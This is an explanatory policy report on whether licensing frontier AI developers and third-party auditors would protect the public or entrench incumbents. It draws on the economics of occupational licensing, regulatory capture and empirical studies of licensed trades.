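# Licensing AI Developers and Auditors: Public Protection or Protection for Incumbents?

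## What does it mean to license an AI developer or an auditor?

A licence is legal permission to do something that is against the law without one. Governments license doctors, banks and airlines. Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and legislators have discussed licensing the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the outside auditors that check those companies' models and practices. Supporters want to keep careless firms away from a technology that could injure people who never chose to use it. Opponents expect the rules to protect the leading companies from competition.

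In August 2026 David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences. He also accused Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, of regulatory capture, meaning using public fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). By December Amodei had again asked Congress to act, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

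### From registration to licence

Registration is the least restrictive option. People must give the state their name and details, but they take no test of competence, and the state cannot turn away anyone who complies. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) gave the example of taxi drivers who sign a list and display a number in the cab, so that a passenger who is robbed can identify the driver by the number.

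Certification is a mark of competence, but people can do the work without it. In most American states in Friedman's day, anyone could work as an accountant, but only those who had passed a particular examination could put CPA, for certified public accountant, after their names. If certified accountants become too scarce or expensive, customers can hire uncertified ones, which limits what the certified can charge.

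Accreditation is formal recognition that a body is competent to audit or certify others. For example, a kitchen worker can earn a food handler's card from a training organisation, which is itself checked by an accreditation body. ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* cites the international definition, which requires the accredited body to demonstrate competence, impartiality and consistent operation. Accreditation alone forbids nothing, but it becomes a licence once the law accepts reports or certificates only from accredited bodies.

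A licensing law bars people without a licence from doing the licensed activity. Many American states license barbers, for example, and Friedman noted that under a true licensing law, anyone who practises without a licence risks a fine or jail. The Arizona Legislature's *41-3501. Definitions* lists measures from least to most restrictive, starting with private certification, continuing through disclosure rules, inspections and compulsory insurance, and ending with licensing.

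A law's name is a poor guide to which of these a state has adopted. OPLR (2025), the Utah office that reviews occupational rules, warns that some states use "registration" or "certification" for what is in effect a licence, while some so-called licences are effectively voluntary. In AI policy, President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). But the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that the resulting framework is voluntary in name only, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) suspects much the same. The practical test is whether a company could go ahead without permission and without penalty.

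Schemes also move along the scale over time. Friedman observed that states kept reserving more tasks for certified accountants, which turned certification into licensing task by task. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an AI standards body that would begin with voluntary reviews. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), those reviews could become a condition of market access.

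### Person, firm or product

A licence can attach to a person, to a firm, or to a product or act. In AI these would mean quite different things.

| The licence attaches to | Everyday case | For an AI developer | For an AI auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A doctor | Named engineers or safety officers must qualify before they may direct a large training run | Each evaluator who signs an audit report must qualify |
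| A firm | A bank | The company must qualify, and stay qualified, to train or release any model above a set level | The organisation must qualify before its reports count towards a developer's legal duties |
| A product or act | A drug | Each training run, or each release, needs its own approval | Each audit needs approval, for instance after a check for financial ties to the developer |

Most of the debate about developers concerns the second and third rows. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described a licence for release, similar to the approval a drug needs before sale, and a possible further licence for development. They argued for starting at development because thieves can steal a model before release, and a company can use a model extensively in-house without ever selling it. They compared this to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate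 even for test flights. They confined licensing to activities with a potential for large-scale harm where other regulation looks inadequate, and noted that at either stage the state could license the activity or the entity.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating the firm. A drug does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A developer may guard its secrets badly or hire a saboteur, and inspecting one finished model would reveal neither. The paper takes no position on whether the firm's duties should include a licence.

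Whether a regulator licenses the firm or approves each release also affects competition. If each release needs approval, an established company must return to the regulator every time it has a new product. Licensing the firm may instead place the heaviest burden on newcomers, who have no revenue yet to pay for it. Revoking a licence is also harsher than refusing a release, because it stops the whole business rather than one model.

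### Standards and caps

How many providers remain after licensing depends on how the state issues licences. It can license everyone who meets a standard, however many apply, or it can cap the number of licences, as some cities do with taxi permits. Under a cap, once all the licences are taken, the next qualified applicant has to wait or buy out a holder.

Very many providers can operate under a standard. Kahn pointed out in answer to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although all of them must obey food-safety and labour rules. He granted that large chains probably comply more easily.

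A costly standard, however, can act as a cap on the number of providers. Suppose that the providers of some service share $100 million a year equally after their ordinary costs, and that meeting the standard costs each of them $10 million a year. The market can support at most ten providers. If the state adds requirements until compliance costs $25 million, it can support only four, even though the licensing office has refused nobody. If the $100 million then doubled, the standard would leave room for eight providers, whereas a true cap would hold the number at four, and those four would keep the extra money as rent (income beyond what it takes to keep them in business).

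The main question is therefore whether the rules keep anyone out. According to the encyclopaedia article *Licensing, Occupational*, qualifying rules raise prices and earnings if they restrict entry and otherwise leave them unchanged. The size of the increase depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price.

American medicine was Friedman's main example of a standard that worked as a cap. No statute fixed the number of doctors, but a licence required a degree from an approved school, and in almost every state the list of approved schools was identical to one kept by a council of the American Medical Association. During the Depression the council wrote to the schools that they were admitting more students than they could train properly, and within a year or two every school had cut its intake. Hard times might have reduced enrolment anyway, so the letter's effect is uncertain. Friedman's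 second piece of evidence is stronger. Many physicians fled Germany and Austria after 1933, yet the United States admitted no more foreign-trained doctors to practice in the next five years than in the previous five, because the requirements for foreigners tightened. Friedman chose cases that suited his view that medical licensing should be abolished, but even if that view is wrong, whoever controls the difficulty of the test has considerable control over how many people pass.

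Delay can have the same effect. Sacks predicted long queues of AI models awaiting tests and approval. If a regulator has the staff to examine only six models a year, it can approve at most six that year, even if more would have passed.

### What developers do, and where the law draws the line

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten such firms in the United States in 2025 and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Development has roughly three stages, and a licence could apply at any of them.

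Training is the computation that produces a model. The developer takes a network with a vast number of adjustable values, or parameters, feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, and adjusts the parameters until the network predicts the next token well. Further training shapes how the model reasons and answers. During internal use, staff test the model and may use it for the company's own research. Finally, the developer may release the model, either by offering it as an online service, which it can later change or withdraw, or by publishing the trained parameters (the "weights"). Anyone can copy published weights, so they cannot be recalled.

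To decide which developers a rule covers, legislators have often turned to a compute threshold: an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which the rule applies. A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and the threshold refers to the total over the whole of training. Engineers commonly estimate that total as

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

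Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. California's legislature chose that figure for SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

The number is an imperfect proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in the same month as the veto. It almost certainly fell below California's threshold, but it beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, partly because it spent more computation on each answer. People can also disagree about whether the count should include a failed run that the developer restarted, or the computation used to generate artificial training data.

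A fixed threshold can also cover too many firms, because as computation gets cheaper, ordinary companies eventually reach a level that once marked the frontier. California's legislators tried to prevent this with a second condition, that the computation cost at least $100 million. Sacks raised the same worry in October 2026 about a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, in a post that 24/7 Wall St. republished in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer a threshold based on the company's budget, such as $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. Either kind of threshold determines only who needs permission. How hard permission is to get is a separate choice, though a low threshold combined with a standard that is expensive to meet would burden small firms most.

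### What auditors examine, and why they need separate treatment

A third-party auditor is an outside organisation that checks a developer's models, practices or claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the auditor's job into verifying particular claims, such as a stated amount of training compute, and comparing the company's conduct with its own published policies, the law and good industry practice. The relevant risks include criminal misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of the model or users' data, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

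Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine training processes and governance records and interview staff, as well as test the finished model, because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer has used it. They propose four levels of assurance. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The two highest levels were not yet feasible. This complicates licensing auditors, because an exam can only test mastery of existing methods, and a demanding exam written too early could entrench today's weak ones.

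Developers create the risk, while auditors report on it, often for a fee from the company they are judging. A barber's customers will avoid a bad barber, but a developer may be content with an undemanding auditor. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have each frontier developer engage at least one "qualified" independent evaluator, so somebody must decide who qualifies. The policy also anticipates that companies will look for the most lenient evaluator, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the proposed remedy, a system for rating and assigning evaluators.

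Limiting the number of licences has different effects for developers and auditors. Removing a developer reduces competition, but it also removes a place where a dangerous model might be built or stolen. Removing an auditor doesn't remove any dangerous activity. It may take away a lenient auditor that companies could have chosen, or it may only reduce the capacity for audits. A shortage of auditors can also limit the number of developers. If the law requires ten developers to pass an audit every year and the licensed auditors have the staff for six, the other four can't meet the requirement.

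## When does limiting the number of providers help the public, and when does it only raise prices?

If fewer firms are allowed to sell a service and demand stays the same, its price goes up. This hurts customers, so anyone who wants to limit the number of providers has to point to an offsetting benefit, such as better work or less harm to bystanders.

### When buyers cannot judge quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to explain how bad products can drive out good ones. Owners know whether their cars are good but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. The owners of good cars therefore prefer to keep them.

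Akerlof's model shows how a market can collapse when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from zero to $20,000. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $10,000. At $6,000, more owners of better cars refuse to sell, and the average car on offer is worth only $4,500 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold. Akerlof concluded that dishonesty costs more than cheated customers lose, because it also drives honest sellers out of business.

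"The Market for Lemons" lists licensing among its remedies, along with guarantees, brand names and chains. Its used-car example, in which trade stops because buyers cannot judge quality, can be extended to show how a minimum standard could work. Suppose the state bans the sale of any car worth less than $8,000 to its owner. At a price of $20,000, all the remaining owners will sell. The average car is then worth $14,000 to its owner and $21,000 to a buyer, so trade resumes. The ban does not help people who want something cheaper, since a buyer who would value a $5,000 car at $7,500 still cannot get one.

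Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) showed that quality tends to deteriorate in markets of this kind, and that a minimum standard helps in some of them. The standard helps if quality is cheap to provide, according to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist. Leland also acknowledged that certification would probably work better still, leaving some people better off and nobody worse off.

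Whether licensing helps depends on what good providers could earn elsewhere. In Akerlof's used-car market, the owners of the best cars give up the most by selling. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, assumed instead that better suppliers have lower opportunity costs. Under that assumption, quality is not generally too low and licensing does not always help. So a licence is not justified just because buyers can't judge quality.

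Unlike a car, a professional can decide how well to perform. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treated a licence as a compulsory investment in training. Training makes good work easier, so a trained provider has less to gain by skimping. Licensing therefore helps customers who care a great deal about quality but hurts those who would have settled for less. It may do more good than harm overall if customers cannot observe how much training a provider has. If they can, it only does harm, because anyone who wants a well-trained provider can already choose one. Certification also has a drawback, because providers may overtrain to impress customers.

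Friedman thought certification met almost all the arguments for protecting ignorant customers. The state could tell people who was competent and leave them free to choose someone else. He also objected to judging licensing by the quality of the people who hold licences. When a colleague asked a meeting of lawyers whether the law should forbid car makers to sell anything below the standard of a Cadillac, one replied that the country could afford only Cadillac lawyers. Friedman argued that if only first-rate doctors may practise, some patients will have no doctor, and measuring the average quality of licensed doctors leaves those patients out.

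Members of the public who read an AI audit report often cannot judge its quality, even when the developer that paid for it can. Certifying auditors helps if readers check for certification and the developer cares what they think. Otherwise the developer can hire an uncertified auditor.

### What a cap costs

A small example makes the cost of limiting numbers easier to see. Suppose customers buy Q units of a service each year, and the price at which they do so is

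P = 100 − Q.

Each unit costs 20 to provide, including a normal return on the provider's money, and each provider can serve 10 units. Customers can judge quality, and the service affects nobody else.

With free entry, new providers arrive until the price falls to 20. Eight providers then sell 80 units in total and earn no rent. Most customers would have paid more than 20, and their surplus, the total difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay, is ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200.

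If the state issues only five licences, the five providers can serve 50 units, and the price rises to 50. Each unit brings in 30 more than it costs, so the rent is 300 per licence, or 1,500 in total. The customers' surplus falls by 1,950, to ½ × 50 × 50 = 1,250. Of that loss, 1,500 goes to the providers. Nobody receives the other 450, which is the net value of the 30 units that customers would have bought at cost but now go without.

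The loss may be larger than 450, because firms will spend money to obtain a rent. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, counted lobbying for such favours as a cost on top of the usual losses from a monopoly. If applicants spent the whole 1,500 on lobbyists and lawyers, the total loss would be 1,950.

It also matters who chooses the number. With four licences the price would be 60 and the total rent 1,600, the most that any number of licences can produce. With three, the total would be 1,500 again, but each holder would get 500. So the holders have good reason to want fewer than five. Leland similarly found that a profession that sets its own quality standards will probably set them too high. Its members collect the extra income, while customers and rejected applicants bear the cost.

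### Why producers ask for licences

Friedman noted that legislatures always justify licensing as a protection for the public, yet the people who press for it are almost always members of the trade. He explained this by saying that each member of the trade has more at stake than each customer. If 1,950 customers shared the loss in the example equally, each licence holder would gain 300 a year and each customer would lose 1, which is too little to bring many customers to a legislative hearing.

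Members of an occupation often end up running its licensing system. Friedman quoted the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who found in the 1950s that 75 per cent of American occupational licensing boards consisted entirely of people licensed in the occupation. Some licensing conditions had little to do with competence. For instance, a 1952 Texas law required would-be pharmacists to swear that they were not communists.

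Stigler (1971) argued more broadly in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and benefits from it. He reasoned that an influential industry would prefer control over entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. American trucking companies, for example, needed a federal licence, and their number fell for years although the amount of freight grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications arrived every year. The article has become the standard reference for the idea of "regulatory capture", although Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

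Stigler's statistics on licensing only weakly support his argument. He predicted that states would license an occupation earlier if it was large and concentrated in cities, since such groups have more votes and are easier to organise. All the statistically significant results matched his prediction, but more than half were not significant. He conceded that the results were not robust.

Stigler's theory also fits some kinds of regulation better than others. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes the economist Sam Peltzman, who accepted the theory for trucking and occupational licensing but found that it had more trouble explaining environmental regulation. A licence for AI developers would be meant for safety, like pollution rules, but would work by controlling entry, as the trucking rules did. That gives incumbents a reason to want it, which is grounds for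 suspicion, but a rule that suits incumbents may still prevent enough harm to be worthwhile.

### Why people who gained nothing defend the system

A licence that earns 300 a year indefinitely is worth 6,000 at an interest rate of 5 per cent. People who received one free when the cap began gained 6,000. Anyone who buys one from them pays 6,000 and earns only an ordinary 5 per cent return, even though customers still pay 50 instead of 20. If the state then abolishes the cap, the buyer loses the 6,000.

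*The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) uses this reasoning to explain why some industries that receive government favours do no better than others but still have a great deal to lose from reform. Taxis are the usual example. The price of a New York medallion, the permit to run a cab, once reached $1.2 million, according to The Troy Messenger's *The unintended consequences of Uber*, and most owners had bought theirs from someone else.

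Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, argued that New York could not deregulate without wiping out the savings of owner-drivers. Phasing the permits out might not help either, because nobody wants to buy an asset certain to lose its value. In Dublin the authorities gave new licences to established operators, who could sell them to newcomers. This added taxis and compensated the incumbents, but Kay thought it only eased the problem.

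Kay overstated the case in calling the damage from such schemes irreversible. Ride-hailing apps brought in competitors without medallions, a change politicians had found too painful to make, and medallion prices fell by more than a quarter in many cities. Philadelphia had hoped to sell some new medallions for nearly $500,000 each but got $80,000.

Making a licence non-transferable would not entirely avoid the trap, because investors could still buy shares in the company that holds it. They would pay more for those shares if they expected the company to earn rent, and would then lose money if the limit on providers ended.

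### When the service harms other people

Friedman accepted in principle one argument for licensing, which is that a doctor's mistakes can harm people who never chose that doctor, as when they start an epidemic. Economists call this external harm. If a bad doctor harms only a patient who chose that doctor, Friedman saw no reason for the state to step in. External harm therefore reverses the conclusion about the cap in the example.

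Suppose each unit of the service now does 30 of harm to outsiders. Under free entry, the 80 units do 2,400 of harm, which reduces the net benefit from 3,200 to 800. With five licences, the customers' surplus and the rent total 2,750, and the 50 units do 1,500 of harm, which leaves a net benefit of 1,250. The cap therefore makes the public 450 better off, whereas it made them 450 worse off when the service did no harm to outsiders.

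| | Free entry | Five licences | Tax of 30 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Price to customers | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Customers' surplus | 3,200 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Rent to providers | 0 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Revenue to the public | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Total if nobody else is harmed | 3,200 | 2,750 | 2,750 |
| Harm to outsiders at 30 per unit | 2,400 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Total after harm | 800 | 1,250 | 1,250 |

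The cap prevents the harm from 30 units and costs 450, so it is worth having only if the harm exceeds 15 per unit. Even then, the cap may be too tight. If the harm is 30 per unit, the right number of licences is five. Issuing four, which would maximise the holders' total rent, would leave the public with 1,200, and issuing three would leave it with 1,050.

A tax of 30 per unit does exactly as much good as the cap. Customers again pay 50 and buy 50 units, but the 1,500 goes to the treasury. The state could get the same result by auctioning the five licences each year, since firms would bid up to 300 for each. Stigler made the same comparison for oil imports. He argued that if the government had wanted to limit imports for national defence, a tariff would have kept the profits for the treasury, whereas import quotas gave them to the refiners.

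Some caps have a public purpose. Offsetting Behaviour's *Liquor traps* (2013) explains that cities limit the number of bars and liquor shops in the hope of reducing the trouble caused by drunks, but the permits can become very valuable, and their owners then stand to lose if the city changes its mind. Giving permits away creates this problem even when the city has a good reason for the cap. The city could tax those who would gain from reform and compensate the owners, but voters regularly oppose this.

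This argument for a cap applies to AI developers, whose models may harm outsiders, but not to auditors, because an honest audit protects outsiders. If each unit in the example gave outsiders a benefit of 30 instead of a harm, free entry would be worth 5,600 and the cap only 4,250. A case for limiting the number of auditors has to rest on their conduct, for instance on the claim that a few well-paid auditors would do more honest work.

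### Can rent buy good conduct?

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what makes a firm keep its promises when no court will enforce them. They assumed that customers can't judge quality before they buy, but that all of them learn immediately if a firm has cheated and never buy from it again. A firm that only just covers its costs will still cheat, because it has no profit on future sales to lose. A firm that earns rent will stay honest if its future rents are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

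A licence can work in the same way, with a regulator in place of the customers. In the example it is worth 6,000, which the holder forfeits if the regulator revokes it. But the regulator has to discover the misconduct and then actually take the licence away, so the holder is deterred only if

gain from misconduct < chance of detection × chance of revocation once detected × value of the licence.

If the regulator detects half of all misconduct and revokes the licence in a fifth of the cases it detects, a provider's expected loss from misconduct is 0.5 × 0.2 × 6,000 = 600. Doubling the rent would raise this to 1,200, at the customers' expense. Revoking the licence in every case it detects would raise the loss to 3,000 without increasing prices. A provider who bought the licence would be equally deterred, because they would lose the 6,000 they paid for it.

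Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how much rent is necessary. If good work costs c, the worst work that a seller can pass off as good costs c₀, and the interest rate per period is r, then the price must be at least

c + r(c − c₀).

Suppose good work costs 100, bad work costs 60, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. If customers always notice bad work after one period, the seller needs a premium of 4 above cost to stay honest. The premium rises to 40 if they notice only one time in ten, and to about 64 if they always notice but take ten periods. Paying a premium is therefore an expensive way to secure good conduct when misconduct is hard to see.

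A minimum standard lowers the premium needed to deter cheating. If an enforceable rule stops the seller from doing any work that costs less than 80, the seller has less to gain from cheating, and the premium in the original case falls from 4 to 2. In the version of the paper published in 1983, Shapiro concluded that the best standard generally excludes some products that some customers would like to buy, much as the ban on cheap cars did.

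Doctors' leaders had long made a cruder version of the argument, that too many doctors would mean low incomes and unethical practices. Friedman found it extraordinary for them to say they "must be paid to be ethical", and he doubted that the price would have any limit. Klein and Leffler would reply that the threat of losing the income keeps people honest, so the price is limited by what they could gain from cheating. That limit disappears if a cheat can expand sales enormously at little cost. In their model, at an interest rate of 5 per cent, the danger begins when a cheat could increase output about twentyfold. Software companies can copy their products almost for free, so they may be closer to this exception than doctors are.

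Klein and Leffler relied on customers to punish bad work, but a customer who gets a cheap and useful AI model from a careless developer has little reason to leave. A developer with a lenient auditor may even prefer to keep that auditor. The regulator would have to punish careless developers and lenient auditors instead, and it may not learn of a developer's carelessness until something has gone badly wrong.

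The threat of losing a licence can also fail even when misconduct is discovered. Klein and Leffler assumed that a firm caught cheating could not start again under another name, so a regulator would have to stop the partners of a disgraced audit firm from founding a new one. They also showed that the incentive to behave honestly disappears if everyone knows when the firm's business will end. If the state announces that a cap will end in three years, the threat becomes much weaker, and licence holders have more reason to misbehave before then. Finally, if there are only five providers, closing one removes a fifth of the service. A regulator will find that easier to do if other qualified firms are waiting to take the licence.

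None of this requires the state to restrict entry. In Klein and Leffler's model, anyone can enter the market. Customers refuse suspiciously low prices, and firms spend their extra income on assets such as advertising and expensive shop signs, which become worthless if the firm loses its good name. Klein and Leffler also mention a bond that a firm forfeits if it breaks the rules. A bond of 6,000 would give a provider as much to lose as the licence does, and if the provider earned interest on the money, the bond would add little to what customers pay. However, it would favour firms with cash to spare.

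MacLeod reviewed the research on contracts that cannot cover every eventuality and found that paying a premium is generally not the most efficient way to secure good behaviour. In many situations, performance pay and better law would work better. The regulator also needs to know providers' costs. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* makes this point about customers, who are reassured by a high price only if they know that it leaves the seller enough profit to lose.

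Having few providers may also help the public by encouraging self-regulation. *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation* (Gehrig and Jost, 1995) found that suppliers have more incentive to set up a body to police themselves when there are few of them and checking costs little. But a small group may also find it easier to agree to keep others out.

### What the example leaves out

In the example, five providers can serve only 50 units, so limiting the number of firms also limits output. In practice, firms can often expand. Stigler noted that a trucking company could add trucks under the same licence, which is why truckers wanted the government to control prices as well. A handful of AI developers could probably serve every customer, given enough computers. Capping their number might therefore weaken competition and raise prices without much reducing the use of AI or the resulting harm.

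The example also assumes that every unit does the same harm. Suppose instead that the danger is a disaster, which each provider has a 1 per cent chance of causing in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 7.7 per cent with eight providers and 4.9 per cent with five, however much each sells. If the danger comes only from the most advanced model in existence, cutting eight developers to five might make no difference to the risk.

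A cap can also be better than a tax when the harm per unit rises with the number of units sold. Suppose customers will pay 20 more per unit than the government expected. With a tax of 30 they would buy 70 units, but a cap would hold them to 50. The extra 20 units are worth having if the harm stays at 30 per unit, but the cap is safer if the harm climbs steeply after the fiftieth unit.

The example also leaves out innovation. All the providers offer the same service at the same cost, so the only loss from excluding three of them is their output. In practice, one of the three might have found a cheaper or safer method. Friedman blamed medical licensing for slowing the spread of group practices with prepaid fees, because the American Medical Association opposed them and had considerable power over which doctors could work in hospitals. He argued that people should have been free to try such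 practices, though he did not claim to know that they were better.

Lastly, the example leaves out quality. If licensing makes providers better, customers may be willing to pay more, so part of the higher price is no loss to them. The size of this effect has to be measured. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) allowed for it when they compared occupations that some American states license and others don't. They still estimated that licensing destroys on average 12 per cent of the combined gains that workers and customers get from an occupation.

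## What have studies of licensed occupations found about quality and price?

American states often differ in which occupations they license. For example, 21 states license dispensing opticians, who supply prescription glasses, and the other 29 don't. Economists use such differences to estimate how licensing affects pay, prices and quality. The method works only if states with stricter rules don't differ in some other way that affects these outcomes. Most doubts about these studies concern that assumption or how the researchers measured quality.

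### Who bears the cost?

Kleiner and Soltas based their estimate of a 12 per cent loss on a US government survey of 624,723 workers in 483 occupations. They calculated the share of workers in each occupation and state who held a licence, then checked whether pay and employment differed where that share was unusually high for both the state and the occupation. They estimated that moving an occupation from wholly unlicensed to wholly licensed raises hourly wages by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, but cuts the number of workers by 29 per cent. The number aged 25 or under falls by 48 per cent, partly because qualifying takes time.

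Kleiner and Soltas used people's choices to turn these figures into gains and losses. If higher pay made up for the burden of qualifying, the occupation would attract at least as many workers as before. It attracts fewer, so licensing must make the work less appealing overall. If customers valued the better quality more than they disliked the higher price, they would spend more in total on the service, assuming they can easily switch to and from other services. Total spending seems to fall by about 11 per cent (15 plus 3 minus 29), although this estimate is imprecise.

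On this reasoning, workers bear about 70 per cent of the loss and customers 30 per cent. Higher wages cover only about 60 per cent of what it costs workers to qualify. Customers lose less because the quality they perceive makes up for about 80 per cent of the price increase.

Unlike a cap, a standard that takes a year or more to meet can use up all the extra income it creates. But people already in the occupation are often exempt from a new requirement, so they get the higher wages without having to do the training. Kleiner and Soltas note that this is consistent with incumbents often supporting licensing, even though it leaves later entrants worse off.

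These estimates have wide margins of error. The loss of 12 per cent could plausibly be from about 1 to 22 per cent, and the customers' share of it is too small to distinguish from zero. When Kleiner and Soltas compared only similar occupations within the same state, the estimated fall in employment shrank to about 8 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. They also relied on workers to report their own licences, and about a third of licensed practical nurses, who must have a licence by law, said they had none.

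The 12 per cent figure also excludes doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers value licensing more in occupations that more states license. Extrapolating from that trend, they estimated that licensing raises what customers are willing to pay by about 50 per cent in occupations that every state licenses, which would be enough for it to do more good than harm. They could not test this estimate directly, because no state leaves those occupations unlicensed.

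### Do customers notice?

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied more than a million requests, made over more than eight months, on an American website where customers describe a home-improvement job and professionals send quotes. The website shows a badge beside a professional's name once it has verified their licence, usually a few days after they upload it. The professional's qualifications don't change when the badge appears, so a sudden increase in hiring at that point would show that customers cared about the badge. The study found no such increase, though a professional's first review did bring in more work. Even if the small estimated effect of the badge is real, it is only about as large as the effect of a $3 discount on a $200 job.

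Customers may ignore the badge because they assume everyone has a licence. Farronato and colleagues also surveyed 5,219 people who had recently hired someone for home improvements. Fewer than 1 per cent listed licensing among their three main reasons for choosing that person, and 37 per cent didn't know whether the law required a licence for the job. Yet 53 per cent supported licensing rules and 16 per cent opposed them. People who trust the state to keep out incompetent electricians have little reason to check for themselves. In the published version, Farronato and colleagues (2024) report some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes.

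To find out whether licensing rules improve the work, Farronato and colleagues scored how strict each state's rules are for each occupation, based on fees, exams, education, experience and minimum age. Painting contractors in Massachusetts, who only have to pay $250, are about one standard deviation below the average score. Plumbers in Rhode Island, who must be at least 22, have five years' experience, pay $737 and pass two exams, are about one standard deviation above it.

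An increase of one standard deviation in the strictness of licensing reduced the number of quotes by 2.2 per cent and raised the price customers paid by 3.2 per cent. For jobs likely to cost more than $1,000, the same increase raised prices by about 21 per cent. Customers were no more likely to give five stars or to return to the website where they had requested quotes. The share of five-star reviews was 48 per cent, and the estimates make it unlikely that stricter licensing raised it by more than about one percentage point.

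Farronato and colleagues excluded occupations in states that had no statewide rules for them, so their study compares stricter licences with looser ones. It can't show what would happen if a state abolished a licence. It also covers only people who hire through a website with reviews, who may need the protection of licensing less than someone choosing from a telephone directory.

Other studies of online platforms have found similar results. Marginal Revolution's *Does Angi Recommend Occupational Licensing?* (2023) describes a paper by Blair and Fisher, who found that pool contractors became harder to find in New Jersey, relative to other states, after the state began licensing them. Blair and Fisher also reviewed three earlier platform studies, including the one by Farronato and colleagues. In those studies, licensing raised prices but did not improve customers' ratings or the platforms'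 own measures of safety.

### Midwives and deaths in childbirth

The best evidence in favour of licensing comes from *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020), which examined American midwifery laws from 1900 to 1940. Childbirth was far more dangerous then, and an average of 648 mothers died for every 100,000 live births in the study's data. Nearly half of maternal deaths at the turn of the century were due to childbed fever, an infection that doctors and midwives could spread with unwashed hands. Most women gave birth at home with a single doctor or midwife, so that person's competence mattered a great deal.

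Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states introduced licences for midwives. Anderson and colleagues compared the change in death rates after each law with the change over the same years in states whose rules did not change. They found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by 7 to 8 per cent, or about 44 deaths per 100,000 births. Midwives attended about 40 per cent of births before the First World War. If the whole improvement was among their patients, those women's risk of dying fell by about 18 per cent.

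Deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth did not fall when the laws came in, although they should have if a general improvement in hygiene had caused the fall in mothers' deaths. Mothers' deaths also did not start to fall before the laws took effect. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that doctors and midwives had begun to record such deaths under other causes. The exact size of the effect is less certain. In a separate analysis of cities, the estimate dropped from about 20 per cent to 6.7 per cent when they allowed each city to have its own trend.

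Many of these licences were easy to get. Mississippi set no exam and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor when a birth went wrong. Eight of the 18 states with data from before and after the law required only basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Even the lightest requirements reduced deaths by about 5 per cent. The effect looked larger in states that required midwifery school, but Anderson and colleagues couldn't rule out that all the laws worked equally well.

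These figures also address Friedman's objection about people left without a provider by licensing. The death rate covers every mother in the state, including any who gave birth without help because their midwife had stopped work. The laws don't seem to have caused a shortage of trained midwives. Census figures suggest a modest increase, though not a statistically significant one. Nobody counted the untrained neighbours and relatives who also delivered babies, so the effect on the total supply is unknown.

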